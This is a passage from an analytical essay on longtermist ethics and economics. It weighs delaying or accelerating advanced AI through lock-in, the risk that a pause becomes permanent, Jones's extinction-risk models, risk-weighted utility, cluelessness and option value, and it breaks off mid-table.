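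People able to edit their own beliefs could also lock in their faith or party loyalty, and others might face strong pressure to do the same to prove that they were sincere. Parents and AI developers could give the next generation the moral views of the present one. If moral progress has depended partly on older people dying and younger ones thinking differently, that progress could then stop.

### The long reflection

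The most ambitious proposal for avoiding such mistakes is the *long reflection*. The Global Priorities Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, described it as a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilisation works out what is ultimately of value. According to a passage in *Quotes about the long reflection*, the period might come before an irreversible decision such as whether to spread to the stars. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, cites suggestions that it last "centuries (or more)", from Ord, and perhaps a million years, from MacAskill.

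On the impersonal view, spending a thousand years on reflection loses little value only if the world is already safe. If each year of delay loses a billionth of the future's value, a thousand years loses a millionth, and the reflection would be worthwhile if it made the future even slightly better. But at a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity would have only a 37 percent chance of surviving those thousand years. Even at 0.01 percent a year, it would have a 10 percent chance of not surviving, so the reflection would need to raise the value of the future by at least 11 percent to be worthwhile.

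Supporters therefore think the reflection should begin after humanity has reduced existential risk to a very low level. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *long reflection* notes that getting there would almost certainly require irreversible decisions about global government, space and the enhancement of human minds. Those are the decisions people were going to reflect on, so a world safe enough to wait a thousand years might already have locked in a great deal.

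Larks (2022) argues in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* that restrictions on physical progress could also damage people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. A society that forbids most large changes has to discourage the people who want them, which hinders open debate. A looser version of the long reflection is less vulnerable. According to *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord never meant the proposal to be very exact, and a literal thousand-year freeze isn't tenable. The essay proposes the more modest aim of preventing private actors from accidentally transforming the universe before anyone has thought about it.

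The case for a long reflection gives little reason to build AI faster or slower. Superintelligence could arrive early, cure the diseases of people now alive and help them think, while everyone agreed to wait a few centuries before settling the galaxies. The long reflection is a reason to delay AI only if AI would arrive together with a lock-in that left no time for reflection. MacAskill thinks this is a real danger, because AI could speed up invention so much that most of the relevant technologies would be developed within years or decades.

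### How a pause could last forever

Bostrom describes how people could postpone superintelligence indefinitely without ever deciding to give it up. Someone who has resolved to swim stands at the edge of cold water and thinks "not yet", then thinks it again a minute later. An ordinary discount rate could explain this only if it were around 50 percent a minute. People could put off a launch in the same way. Suppose the benefits of launching are worth 3 and the danger 2, but people count any danger twice when it is immediate. They will schedule a launch for ten years' time, but when the day comes the danger feels like 4, so they postpone it by another ten years, and they do this every time.

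Endless postponement can happen even if everybody is perfectly consistent. The people who control the decision may always be fairly healthy and not very old, and such people do best by waiting a few decades. By then, others of the same age and health will have replaced them and will have the same reason to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this in a world with many developers. He worries more about a single dominant power, or an international body with broad discretion over timing.

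Some past moratoria were lifted, but others led to lasting bans or restrictions. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended part of its nuclear programme for three months, then decided to abandon nuclear power, and shut its last reactors in 2023. Many countries' restrictions on human cloning show no sign of ending. But biologists who stopped some genetic engineering experiments in 1974 resumed them after a conference the following year, and the United States lifted a 2014 pause on funding for certain dangerous virus research after three years. The 1975 conference could match precautions to the risk of each type of experiment. Nobody can yet write such rules for superintelligence, so a moratorium on it may be more likely to lead to permanent abandonment, as Germany's did.

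How much a longtermist should worry that a pause will become permanent depends on how much the pause would reduce risk. With Bostrom's rates of safety progress and a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, pausing for 1.3 years once a system is finished raises humanity's chance of survival from 80 to 89 percent if the launch risk starts at 20 percent. Even if a permanent ban would lose the whole value of the future, that pause is worth it unless it has more than a 10 percent chance of becoming permanent. If the launch risk starts at 50 percent, the limit is about 32 percent. If it starts at only 2 percent, a 1 percent chance of a permanent ban makes the pause a mistake.

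The argument also depends on the ban being permanent. At that background risk, a ban that collapses after a century reduces humanity's expected future by about a tenth, mostly because other catastrophes could happen in the meantime. For people alive now, a century-long ban is as bad as a permanent one.

### Enforcement and stagnation

The longer a ban lasts, the more people it has to control. Suppose a dangerous system costs a billion dollars to train today and that better chips and algorithms halve the cost every six months. After two years it costs about $60 million, and inspectors can still look for large data centres. After ten years it costs about $1,000, and they would have to watch ordinary computers in homes and offices. If the ban slowed technical progress so that costs halved only every two years, the system would still cost about $30 million after a decade. But slowing progress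 that much would mean expanding the ban to restrict chip-making and published research.

Bostrom lists a drift towards totalitarianism among the ways a pause could backfire. MacAskill notes that governments would want surveillance during a fast transition too, partly to stop people making bioweapons, and that the same surveillance would help them stay in power. Since a pause and a fast transition both carry a risk of oppression, the fair comparison is between the monitoring that a ban needs and the monitoring that a world full of powerful AI would need. A short halt enforced by counting chips would probably need less monitoring than that world, but a ban lasting decades could need more.

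A halt to progress could also leave the world stuck in a bad state. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without ropes, who will eventually tire and fall if she stays still, and is safe only at the top. Besides prolonging the danger, stagnation could worsen the values that people later lock in. When the economy stops growing, one group can get richer only if another gets poorer, and people may become less tolerant and less willing to cooperate. A civilisation that started growing again after centuries of stagnation might have worse values than ours.

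This is a strong argument against ending growth in general, but a weak one against a pause in AI that lets medicine, energy and the rest of science advance. The case against a pause becomes stronger if those fields come to depend on AI, or if falling populations mean that only AI can keep research going.

### Whether values and institutions are improving

If advanced AI will bring a lock-in whenever it arrives, it should ideally arrive when the people in charge have the best values and the best checks on their power. Longtermists who think the world is slowly becoming wiser therefore have a reason to delay advanced AI, while those who think democracy is decaying have a reason to speed it up.

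The effect could easily be as large as the effect of safety research. In the earlier example of a 20 percent launch risk that falls by a tenth each year, waiting 11 years raises humanity's chance of survival from 80 to 93 percent. Suppose that a coalition leading the transition today would have a 70 percent chance of being decent, and that an indecent one would lock in a future worth nothing. Launching now then gives a 56 percent chance of a good outcome. If the chance of a decent coalition falls to 60 percent during the wait, the chance of a good outcome is still 56 percent, because the decline cancels the gain from 11 years of safety work. If it rises to 80 percent, the chance of a good outcome reaches 74 percent.

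The evidence is mixed. Over two centuries, many countries abolished slavery and gave women the vote. More recently, Forethought points out, leaders have entrenched themselves in countries including Russia, China, Turkey and Belarus. MacAskill also suggests that the American founders may turn out to have shaped the far future. This would happen if the liberal values in their constitution survive until the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds them into AI-enforced institutions. Someone who finds this prospect attractive, and who expects America's lead or its liberalism to weaken, has a reason to favor speed that is unrelated to economic growth.

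Supporters of any leading country or company can use that reasoning to argue that the transition should happen while their own side is ahead, and its rivals then have to hurry to prevent it. If they all act on this belief, they create the race that leaves nobody time to choose carefully. Someone who would be content with several different winners, and mainly fears that one of them will rule alone, has much less reason to join the race.

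### Whether the effects of delay wash out

Barnett rejects long-run arguments for delay because he expects the effects of a delay to fade. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, he says supporters of delay would have to show that it puts the world on a lastingly better path, rather than only postponing a transition to AI control that will come anyway. He thinks most people would be deeply sceptical of a similar claim about housing or healthcare.

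The standard reply is that lock-in would make the effects last. The effects of housing policies fade because later governments can change the policies. If the transition to advanced AI settles who holds power and what they want, a delay could have lasting effects just by changing the conditions at that moment. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball's path is wildly unpredictable but the ball always ends up in one slot.

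The comparison also shows the weakness of this reply. Spinning the wheel a second later may permanently change where the ball lands, but nobody can say whether the new slot is better. Barnett asks for an effect that is predictable as well as permanent, and lock-in only makes it permanent. Vasco Grilo, a commenter on his essay, adds that how far ahead people can predict depends on how much the world changes in the meantime. If growth became ten times as fast, he would expect people who could predict decades ahead to be able to predict only years ahead.

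If researchers make good use of a delay to test AI systems, an accidental takeover should become less likely, whoever is in charge. It is much harder to predict whether a delay would favour the United States or China, or which of them would govern better a thousand years from now. Lock-in is therefore a stronger reason to delay for the sake of AI safety than to delay in order to influence which government leads.

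Barnett and David Denkenberger discussed how much permanence the case for delay needs. Denkenberger agreed that humans will probably lose control eventually, but replied that the stakes would be astronomical even if the probability of that were 99 percent, or 99.9999999 percent.

His first figure is more persuasive than his second. If a year's delay cuts the risk of a worthless AI takeover by one percentage point, and s is the chance that a takeover avoided now is avoided for good, the delay saves 0.01 × s of the future's value. If s is 1 percent, that is a ten-thousandth of the future, or 100,000 times the waste from a year's delay. If s is one in a billion, the saving is only a hundredth of the waste, so delaying would be a mistake even though an enormous number of lives would still be at stake. With a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, s has to be above 10 percent for the delay to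 be worthwhile.

MacAskill doubts that human extinction would leave the universe permanently empty, which is the reason many people who think that most effects wash out make an exception for extinction. If humans died out but most other mammals did not, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation, and he puts the chance that aliens would otherwise settle this part of the universe at around 50 percent. If those civilisations would be as good as ours, human extinction might lose only about a quarter of what longtermists usually suppose, whereas a hostile AI that spread through space would leave no room for other civilisations. Background risks such as pandemics would then matter less compared with an AI takeover, and the threshold for s would fall to about 2.5 percent.

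Even a modest value of s requires humanity to stay safe from AI takeover for as long as humanity lasts, which requires some kind of lock-in. People who want to keep the future open would still have to make at least that protection permanent. Anyone who says the effects of a delay will fade, but also warns that a pause would ruin the far future by becoming a permanent ban, has to explain why the ban would last when other effects would not.

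### One halt, counted from both sides

People who favour delay often consider the risk that a tyrant could win a technological race but overlook the risk that the inspections used to enforce a delay could become permanent. People who favour speed tend to do the opposite. The short, inspected halt that Bostrom suggests for the United States and China shows how much weighing both risks matters.

The numbers below are invented to illustrate a case in which the halt lasts two years and every outcome in the table loses the whole value of the future.

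| How the future is lost | No halt | Two-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 10% | 7% |
| The winner of the race rules permanently | 10% | 8% |
| The halt becomes a permanent ban | 0% | 2% |
| The inspection system becomes a permanent tyranny | 0% | 1% |
| Another catastrophe happens during the halt | 0% | 0.2% |
| Total | 20% | 18.2% |

With everything included, the halt lowers the risk by 1.8 percentage points. Someone who leaves out the permanent ban and the inspectors' tyranny will think it lowers the risk by 4.8 points. Someone who includes those two but leaves out the winner of the race will think it raises the risk by 0.2 points, and will oppose a policy they would support if they counted lock-in on both sides. The halt would do more harm than good if the combined chance of a permanent ban and a permanent tyranny were above 4.8 percent, instead of 3 percent.

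Most of these figures depend on the terms of the agreement. If the halt ends "when AI is safe", officials can always find a reason to extend it. If it ends on a fixed date unless both countries vote to renew it, either country can prevent the endless postponement that Bostrom describes, but either can also restart the race too early. Inspecting only a few dozen large data centres gives inspectors little power over ordinary citizens, which limits the risk of tyranny, but it also makes smaller projects easier to hide.

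A halt enforced by people is easier to cheat on but also easier to end, because inspectors retire, governments fall, and countries can walk out of treaties. Forethought's essay describes a stronger kind of treaty, in which both countries build all their military and police AI to obey its terms. If that became possible, it would prevent cheating, but a mistake in the text could last as long as the treaty. Two countries negotiating a halt today could agree that no AI system will enforce it, and that any later treaty that AI does enforce must have an expiry date.

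## How attitudes to risk and uncertainty change the answer

The comparisons so far have mostly multiplied values by probabilities and picked the larger total. Many people would hesitate to decide humanity's future that way, and they often explain that they are risk-averse. The phrase covers at least four attitudes, which can lead to different views about speed:

- Extra good may matter less to someone who already has a lot of it.
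- Someone may give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify.
- Someone may dislike acting on probabilities that nobody knows.
- Someone may want to be confident that their own action makes a difference.

If the only possible outcomes are extinction and a good future of fixed value, the best option is the one with the highest chance of survival. Diminishing value and extra weight on bad outcomes don't change this, so the earlier formula for humanity's best launch date gives the same date however cautious the planner is. These attitudes start to matter when the futures in which humanity survives differ in value, for example when some are richer than others or one is a lasting tyranny.

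### Wealth against the risk of extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk a planner should accept in exchange for faster growth. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as

v < g ÷ δ

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000 and a year's consumption at $40,000, so v is about 6 today. As people get richer, v rises, and the planner switches the AI off when v reaches 10.

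How long that takes depends on γ, the rate at which extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption is worth the same. In that case, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer if they survive and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and the chance of extinction has reached 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, the planner never switches the AI on, even with logarithmic utility.

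These answers are for people with American incomes. Jones points out that poorer people would accept more risk, because extra consumption is worth more to them. With a γ of 2 and a yearly risk of 2 percent, people who consume half as much as the average American would run the AI for about five years, accepting a 10 percent chance of extinction.

Jones also models a single gamble, in which the planner either adopts AI and faces all the risk at once or continues with 2 percent growth. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

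| γ | Growth rises to 10% | Consumption becomes infinite | Growth rises to 10% and the death rate halves | Consumption becomes infinite and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When γ is 2, utility has an upper limit, so infinite wealth is worth surprisingly little. With Jones's numbers, an average American already has six sevenths of the maximum utility that consumption could provide. A planner would therefore accept a risk of up to one in seven to get infinite consumption instead of today's consumption forever. The figure in the table is half that because ordinary growth would eventually provide much of the gain anyway.

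Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion about AI that can do all valuable work better than people. If nobody can reduce the risk of extinction to zero, the planner in their model often prefers never to build such AI. This preference reverses only if utility has no upper limit.

Economists usually estimate γ at between 1 and 2, a range too wide to settle how much risk is acceptable. With a γ of 1.5, the value in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, Jones's formula gives an acceptable risk of about 10 percent for a rise in growth to 10 percent. Two planners could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether to accept a 15 percent risk because one uses a γ of 1 and the other a γ of 2.

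Longtermists can also apply the idea of diminishing value to the size of a civilisation. In the earlier example, a 1.3-year pause that raised humanity's chance of survival from 80 to 89 percent was worthwhile unless it had more than a 10 percent chance of becoming a permanent ban. That assumed a ban would lose all the future's value. If a lasting civilisation on Earth would be half as good as one spread across the galaxies, the limit rises to about 20 percent. Diminishing value therefore makes a pause easier to justify when the main objection is that it might never end.

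### Longer lives

The acceptable risks are much higher in the last two columns of Jones's table because in those cases AI also halves the death rate, from 1 to 0.5 percent a year. In his model, extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, so people who would accept only a very small risk to become rich would accept a large one to live for 200 years instead of 100.

A longtermist planner is more cautious about AI if it does not lengthen lives, but less cautious if it does. Without longer lives, when γ is 2 and AI makes consumption infinite, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent, and this risk falls to zero as the effective discount rate does. With longer lives, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent.

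The 91 percent figure depends on population growth. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, which gives the future about eleven times as much weight. He gives another example that doesn't require endless growth. If the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, the population doubles, and a utilitarian would accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction to achieve this.

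But that example still assumes there is room for twice as many people. In Bostrom's estimates of astronomical waste, energy and space limit how many people can be alive at once. If the population is at that limit either way, longer lives mean fewer births, and the total number of years lived stays the same. An impersonal utilitarian would then accept almost no risk of extinction for longer lives, unless one life of 200 years is much better than two lives of 100. The large figures in Jones's table are therefore a better guide to what people alive now might accept than to what a longtermist should accept.

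Even for people alive now, the tenth century of life might be worth less than the first. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. His 2026 paper represents this with a curvature of 0.26, a typical value from health economics. This number measures how quickly extra years of good life lose value, so it isn't comparable to Jones's γ of 2, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value.

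With a curvature of 0.26, doubling a person's remaining life makes it about 1.7 times as valuable, so they would want a better than 60 percent chance of doubling it before risking the life they have left. This curvature has a modest effect on Bostrom's launch dates. The table of dates assumes a 3 percent discount rate and that life is twice as good after the launch.

| Risk today | Yearly fall in risk | Best delay without curvature | Best delay with curvature of 0.26 |
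|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | none | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 10% | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 1% | none | 4.4 years |
| 80% | 1% | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |

In the top row, the risk at launch is still 17.9 percent. Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't radically change the results. That is true for the curvatures he tests, which go up to 0.35, but at those values a sufficiently long life is still worth almost any gamble. In the choice between launching now and never launching, a curvature of 0.26 lowers the acceptable risk only from 97 to about 93 percent. Someone who thinks there is a limit to how good a life can be, however long it lasts, would accept much less risk.

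### Paying for safety

So far, Jones's planner can only accept or reject the risk. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI is coming and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person.

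The value of safety spending also depends on how well it works. In Jones's central case, humanity faces a one-time 1 percent risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can eliminate at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's national output would eliminate a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for the decade, which reduces the risk to 0.67 percent. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of output a year, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was very small or spending hardly reduced it.

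These figures count only people alive now. If those people gave some weight to one future generation as large as their own, the best level of spending in the central case would rise to 29.5 percent. By comparison, Ord estimates that people spent about a millionth of world output specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020.

Jones compares AI safety with the response to Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output to fight a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent. They did this largely by limiting economic activity rather than by buying equipment. Governments could similarly slow AI down and give up some of the growth it would bring. They should compare how much risk this removes with how much they could remove by spending the same amount on research or inspections.

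In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley prefer this kind of cost-benefit analysis for democratic governments. They think such governments cannot base policy on the longtermist argument because it would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation. A longtermist who wants these governments to be more cautious can therefore make much of the case by appealing to the interests of living voters, though perhaps not the case for a delay of several decades.

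### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Someone can be risk-averse even if every extra unit of good is worth the same to them. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, describes a person who would choose a guaranteed 30 units of something over a 50 percent chance of 100. The gamble is worth 50 units on average, but most people would think turning it down is reasonable.

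The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of *risk-weighted expected utility* permits this choice. The calculation starts with the value of the worst outcome. Each step up to the next better outcome adds the size of the improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this gives ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², uncertain improvements count for less, and Pettigrew's gamble is worth only 0.5² × 100 = 25.

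Suppose a good future is worth 100, extinction 0 and a lasting tyranny −50, and that launching AI quickly gives a 70 percent chance of a good future and a 30 percent chance of extinction. A long moratorium would make extinction less likely, but the system that enforces it might become a lasting tyranny.

| Outcome | Value | Quick launch | Long moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good future | 100 | 70% | 75% |
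| Extinction | 0 | 30% | 15% |
| Lasting tyranny | −50 | 0% | 10% |

The expected value is 70 in both cases. With squared weights, the options are no longer equal:

Quick launch: 0 + 0.7² × 100 = 49

Long moratorium: −50 + 0.9² × 50 + 0.75² × 100 = 46.75

The chance of avoiding tyranny is 0.9, and the chance of a good future is 0.75. A risk-averse person would choose the quick launch, even though it is twice as likely to end in extinction.

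The dangers could also be the other way round. A quick launch might let a small group seize power permanently, while a slower path avoids this but leaves humanity exposed to other dangers for longer. If the two columns of probabilities are swapped, the same person should choose delay. Aversion to bad outcomes favours whichever speed is less likely to produce the worst one, so it cannot support caution about AI until someone has decided which speed that is.

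The weights also matter less than the probabilities in this example. If the moratorium's chance of a good future rose from 75 to 76.5 percent, and extinction became correspondingly less likely, the two options would be about equal again. A disagreement of two percentage points about the probabilities can therefore outweigh quite strong risk aversion.

### Whether a risk-averse longtermist should prefer extinction

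Someone worried enough about a future worse than extinction might want humanity to end. Pettigrew argues that risk-averse longtermists could be committed to this view. He imagines a donor who can do nothing, give to a charity that reduces the risk of extinction, or give to one that works for a painless end to humanity. Either donation would change the chance of extinction by one in 100,000.

In his example, a long happy future has a one-in-100,000 chance and would contain 10^19 years of wonderful life. A long miserable future would be exactly as bad as the happy one is good, but it is a hundred times less likely. Extinction within a century has a 1 percent chance, and nearly all the remaining probability belongs to a middling future worth far less than the happy one. Preventing extinction makes both long futures slightly more likely. This has very high expected value because it adds much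 more expected happiness than misery.

Squared weights reverse the result by reducing the weight of the happy future from one in 100,000 to one in ten billion and roughly doubling the weight of the miserable one, from one to two in ten million. The misery then counts about 2,000 times as much as the happiness, so making extinction more likely is the better choice.

The result depends heavily on how unlikely the happy future is. If misery is always a hundred times less likely than happiness, squared weights favour preventing extinction once the chance of a long happy future exceeds about 1 percent. Longtermists who think humanity has a good chance of flourishing can therefore be quite risk-averse and still want it to survive. Pettigrew expects many readers to take his conclusion as a reason to reject the moral theory behind it, and he remains agnostic.

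Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that people who fear a miserable future should work directly against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism or factory farming. If the chance of misery falls by a given amount, it is better for the chance of a happy or middling future to rise than for the chance of extinction to rise. They also doubt that anyone could end humanity painlessly. The founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement concedes that his plan would need total compliance and no accidents, so people trying to hasten extinction would probably have to use violence, which could cause the misery they wanted to prevent.

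This reply also applies to arguments about pace. Fear of a tyranny run by AI is a stronger reason to audit military systems for hidden loyalties than to speed up or slow down all AI development.

### Whose attitude to risk should count

A decision about AI exposes billions of people to danger, including many who are more cautious than whoever makes it. Buchak suggests that someone who acts for another person without knowing their attitude to risk should adopt the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. Pettigrew would combine the attitudes of everyone affected and give extra weight to the cautious. In his example, a lead hiker roped to companions in bad weather must choose between climbing on for a magnificent view and going down. He thinks the leader should take the group down if a few of the others would prefer it.

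Kowalczyk and Venkatesh agree that many people will think so, but they attribute this to a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. This explanation fits other cases better. For example, most people think it is fine to give a friend a raffle ticket instead of its cash value without asking how the friend feels about risk, since the worst result is that the friend wins nothing. If consent is what matters, the hiker's case supports Häggström's demand that a majority of the world agree before anyone builds superintelligence, but it doesn't show that future generations' dislike of risk should decide the matter.

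Future generations are especially difficult to include because present choices affect who they will be. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a parent who could have a child early or a different child later. The early child would have equal chances of a very happy and a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. The later child would certainly have a fairly good life, and would grow up to love risk. Either choice is wrong by the standards of the resulting child, because a cautious person would have waited and a risk-lover would have gambled.

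A fast and a slow transition to AI would also produce different people, perhaps with different attitudes to risk. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* argues that no known way of combining such attitudes both works when the population can change and plausibly respects them when the population is fixed. Even if everyone who will ever live were cautious, their caution wouldn't settle which speed to choose, as the moratorium example shows.

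### Unknown probabilities

Most people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one whose mixture they don't know, even if they have no reason to think either colour is more common in the second urn. Economists call this *ambiguity aversion*. It does not clearly favour delaying superintelligence, because nobody knows how dangerous the world would be with or without it.

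One simple way to be ambiguity-averse is to assume the worst plausible probability. Take the earlier example, in which safety work reduces the launch risk by a tenth each year. Suppose the background risk is known to be 0.1 percent a year, but the launch risk today could be anything from 1 to 50 percent. Someone who uses the midpoint would have humanity wait about 31 years, while someone who assumes the worst would have it wait 38.

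Now suppose the launch risk is known to be 20 percent, but the background risk could be anything from 0.01 to 1 percent a year. The midpoint gives a delay of about 14 years. Assuming the worst, a background risk of 1 percent, gives a delay of only 8 years, because a pandemic or war is more likely to come first. Ambiguity aversion therefore favours delay when the risk from AI is less well understood than the background risk, and speed when the reverse is true. Someone who applies it only to AI is assuming that the background risk is known.

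### Wanting to make a difference

A donor may prefer funding medical research that will almost certainly save somebody to spending years on a treaty campaign that will probably fail. Such a donor is averse to the risk that their own work achieves nothing, which is different from wanting the world to be safe. In *On the desire to make a difference*, the philosophers Hilary Greaves, Teruji Thomas, Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that this aversion can lead a group of well-meaning people to a result that is worse by everyone's standards.

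For example, suppose 100,000 people can each either do 1 unit of good for certain or take a 1 percent chance of doing 150. If they all want to be sure of making a difference, they will take the certain unit and do 100,000 units of good in total. If they all gambled independently instead, they would almost certainly do around 150,000, even though each of them would probably achieve nothing.

The example works less well if the gambles succeed or fail together, as they might if everyone campaigns for the same treaty. The group then faces a real risk of achieving nothing, so it makes sense to divide its efforts between different projects. Either way, a person's wish to see results is a poor guide to how fast AI should arrive, because it tends to favour whichever side offers more visible successes. Patients cured by faster medical progress are easier to point to than a catastrophe that didn't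 happen.

### What nobody can predict

Sometimes people can't even put a believable range on the probabilities. Greaves's 2016 paper *Cluelessness* distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about distant effects. In the first, the possibilities cancel out. Helping someone across a road may change the timing of traffic, and eventually which children are born, but we have no more reason to expect a future tyrant if we help than if we don't. In the second, which Greaves calls *complex cluelessness*, people have real reasons to expect good effects and real reasons to expect bad ones, with no principled way to weigh them.

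Delaying AI looks like a case of complex cluelessness. It gives safety researchers more time, but it may also change which country leads, how governments use surveillance and whether a war breaks out. Because of such uncertainty, Barnett concludes that people should judge AI mainly by its near-term effects, such as the lives it could soon save.

Barnett's premise is reasonable, but his conclusion also requires a principle that lets people ignore effects they can't assess. If the distant effects of a delay could be anything from an enormous loss to an enormous gain, knowing that each year of delay also means 62 million deaths doesn't tell anyone whether the delay is good or bad overall. The principle may be defensible, and people seem to follow something like it in ordinary life, but not knowing the distant effects isn't enough to justify it.

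Longtermists usually reply that irreversible outcomes are an exception. If humanity goes extinct in 2030, we can predict that there will be no humans in 3000. It is harder to predict whether a delay would reduce the chance of extinction over the next decade or two, but that is a near-term question of the kind Barnett thinks people can study.

As with lock-in, the exception is a much stronger argument for delay for the sake of AI safety than for delay in the hope that institutions will become wiser. It also doesn't show that the future would be good, and survival counts in favour of delay only for people who believe it would be.

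Barnett also rejects a general rule of extra caution before momentous changes. He knows of no historical case that clearly vindicated such a rule, and he doubts that Britain should have industrialised more slowly. The historical record can't include the most relevant case, a civilisation destroyed by carelessness, because nobody would be left to record it. It does include smaller cases, such as leaded petrol, which went on poisoning children for most of the century after health experts warned about it in the 1920s. This supports caution about particular products with a known danger, but it is much weaker evidence for slowing a whole economy.

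### Tiny chances of enormous value

When people maximize expected value, their decisions can also depend on extremely small probabilities. If the future could contain 10^45 lives, an action with a one in 10^30 chance of saving it is worth 10^15 lives on average, over 100,000 times as many as are alive today. Someone who maximizes expected value would let everyone now alive die for that chance. Philosophers call this *fanaticism*.

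The case for speed can be just as fanatical. Bostrom estimates that 10^23 biological humans could live in a settled supercluster. If the alternative is staying on Earth forever with ten billion people, and value is proportional to population, a planner should accept a 99.99 percent chance of extinction for a 0.01 percent chance of settling the supercluster. Jones similarly found that, with logarithmic utility, a planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction to make consumption infinite, a result he calls unappealing.

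It is difficult to avoid fanaticism without accepting some other strange result. Someone could start with a certain benefit and repeatedly accept trades that cut its probability by a tenth but make it ten times as large. Each trade looks attractive, but after 200 of them the chance of getting anything is less than one in a billion. Anyone who prefers the original benefit to this final gamble must refuse one of the trades along the way, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas prove a general version of this in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*.

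One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a million. But suppose 10,000 researchers could each reduce the risk of extinction by one in two million. If each ignored their own contribution as too small to count, together they would leave half a percentage point of risk in place, or 40 million expected deaths among people now alive. A threshold makes more sense for the combined effect of a policy than for one person's share of it. The alternative is to give value an upper limit, as Jones's higher values of γ do, but then saving a vast future may count for hardly more than saving a merely large one.

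Most of the dispute about speed doesn't involve tiny probabilities. A 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe, or a one-percentage-point reduction in that chance, is similar in size to many risks that people insure against. Tiny probabilities matter when someone cites the size of the future to defend a policy that would almost certainly achieve nothing. Denkenberger, for example, argues that the stakes remain astronomical even if humans are 99.9999999 percent certain to lose control. Someone can reject such arguments and still support a delay that makes a catastrophe noticeably less likely.

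### Waiting in order to learn

Uncertainty can justify waiting even for someone who isn't risk-averse. If one choice is irreversible and the other isn't, waiting keeps both available until people know more. Economists call this benefit *option value*. Jones cites Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's result that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology when some of its harms are irreversible.

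Suppose an AI system is equally likely to be safe or deadly. Launching a safe system is worth 100, launching a deadly one is worth 0, and never launching is worth 60. Launching now has an expected value of 50, so never launching looks better. But suppose people could wait, find out for certain which kind of system it is, and lose 5 percent of the value by waiting. They would launch the safe system and shelve the deadly one:

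0.95 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60) = 76

Waiting to learn is better than launching now or giving up the technology if the tests are good enough. If they always pass safe systems and catch 80 percent of deadly ones, waiting is worth about 70. If they catch less than about 44 percent, waiting is worth less than 60, the value of abandoning the system at once. Waiting also has no option value if developers will launch regardless of the test results.

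Delay can also remove options. People who die during a pause can't be brought back, and a pause that becomes a permanent ban removes the option to launch the technology later. And if Barnett is right that technologies become safe mainly through use, people may learn very little from a complete halt.

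## Adding up the estimates and locating the disagreement

Two longtermists who care equally about the future can still reach opposite conclusions about AI, because they start from different estimates. A rough test helps to find the estimates responsible. On the impersonal view, delaying advanced AI by d years is worthwhile if

Δp × (1 − w) > d × (h + c) + L

The left side is what the delay gains and the right side is what it loses, both as shares of the future's value.

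- Δp is the amount by which the delay lowers the risk of an AI takeover.
- w is the value of an AI-run future, as a share of what the future would otherwise be worth.
- h is the yearly background risk.
- c is the share of the future lost to astronomical waste each year. It is about a billionth, so it hardly ever matters.
- L is the net chance that the slowdown itself ends in lasting harm. A permanent ban adds to it, and preventing a race whose winner would rule forever subtracts from it.

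The background risk is easy to get wrong. It should exclude dangers that advanced AI would not remove, because a danger that continues after the launch is no reason to hurry. It should include the danger from AI systems already in use, which continues during a pause.

Δp must count only the reduction that remains once development resumes. The simplest version of Gan's model assumes that after a pause, a lab picks up where it left off and moves at the same pace as it would have without the pause. Growing computing power makes that assumption false, because a lab that waits has more of it to use afterwards.

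### Two people with the same values

Suppose two people who both hold the impersonal view are considering a ten-year delay. Their numbers are invented for illustration.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
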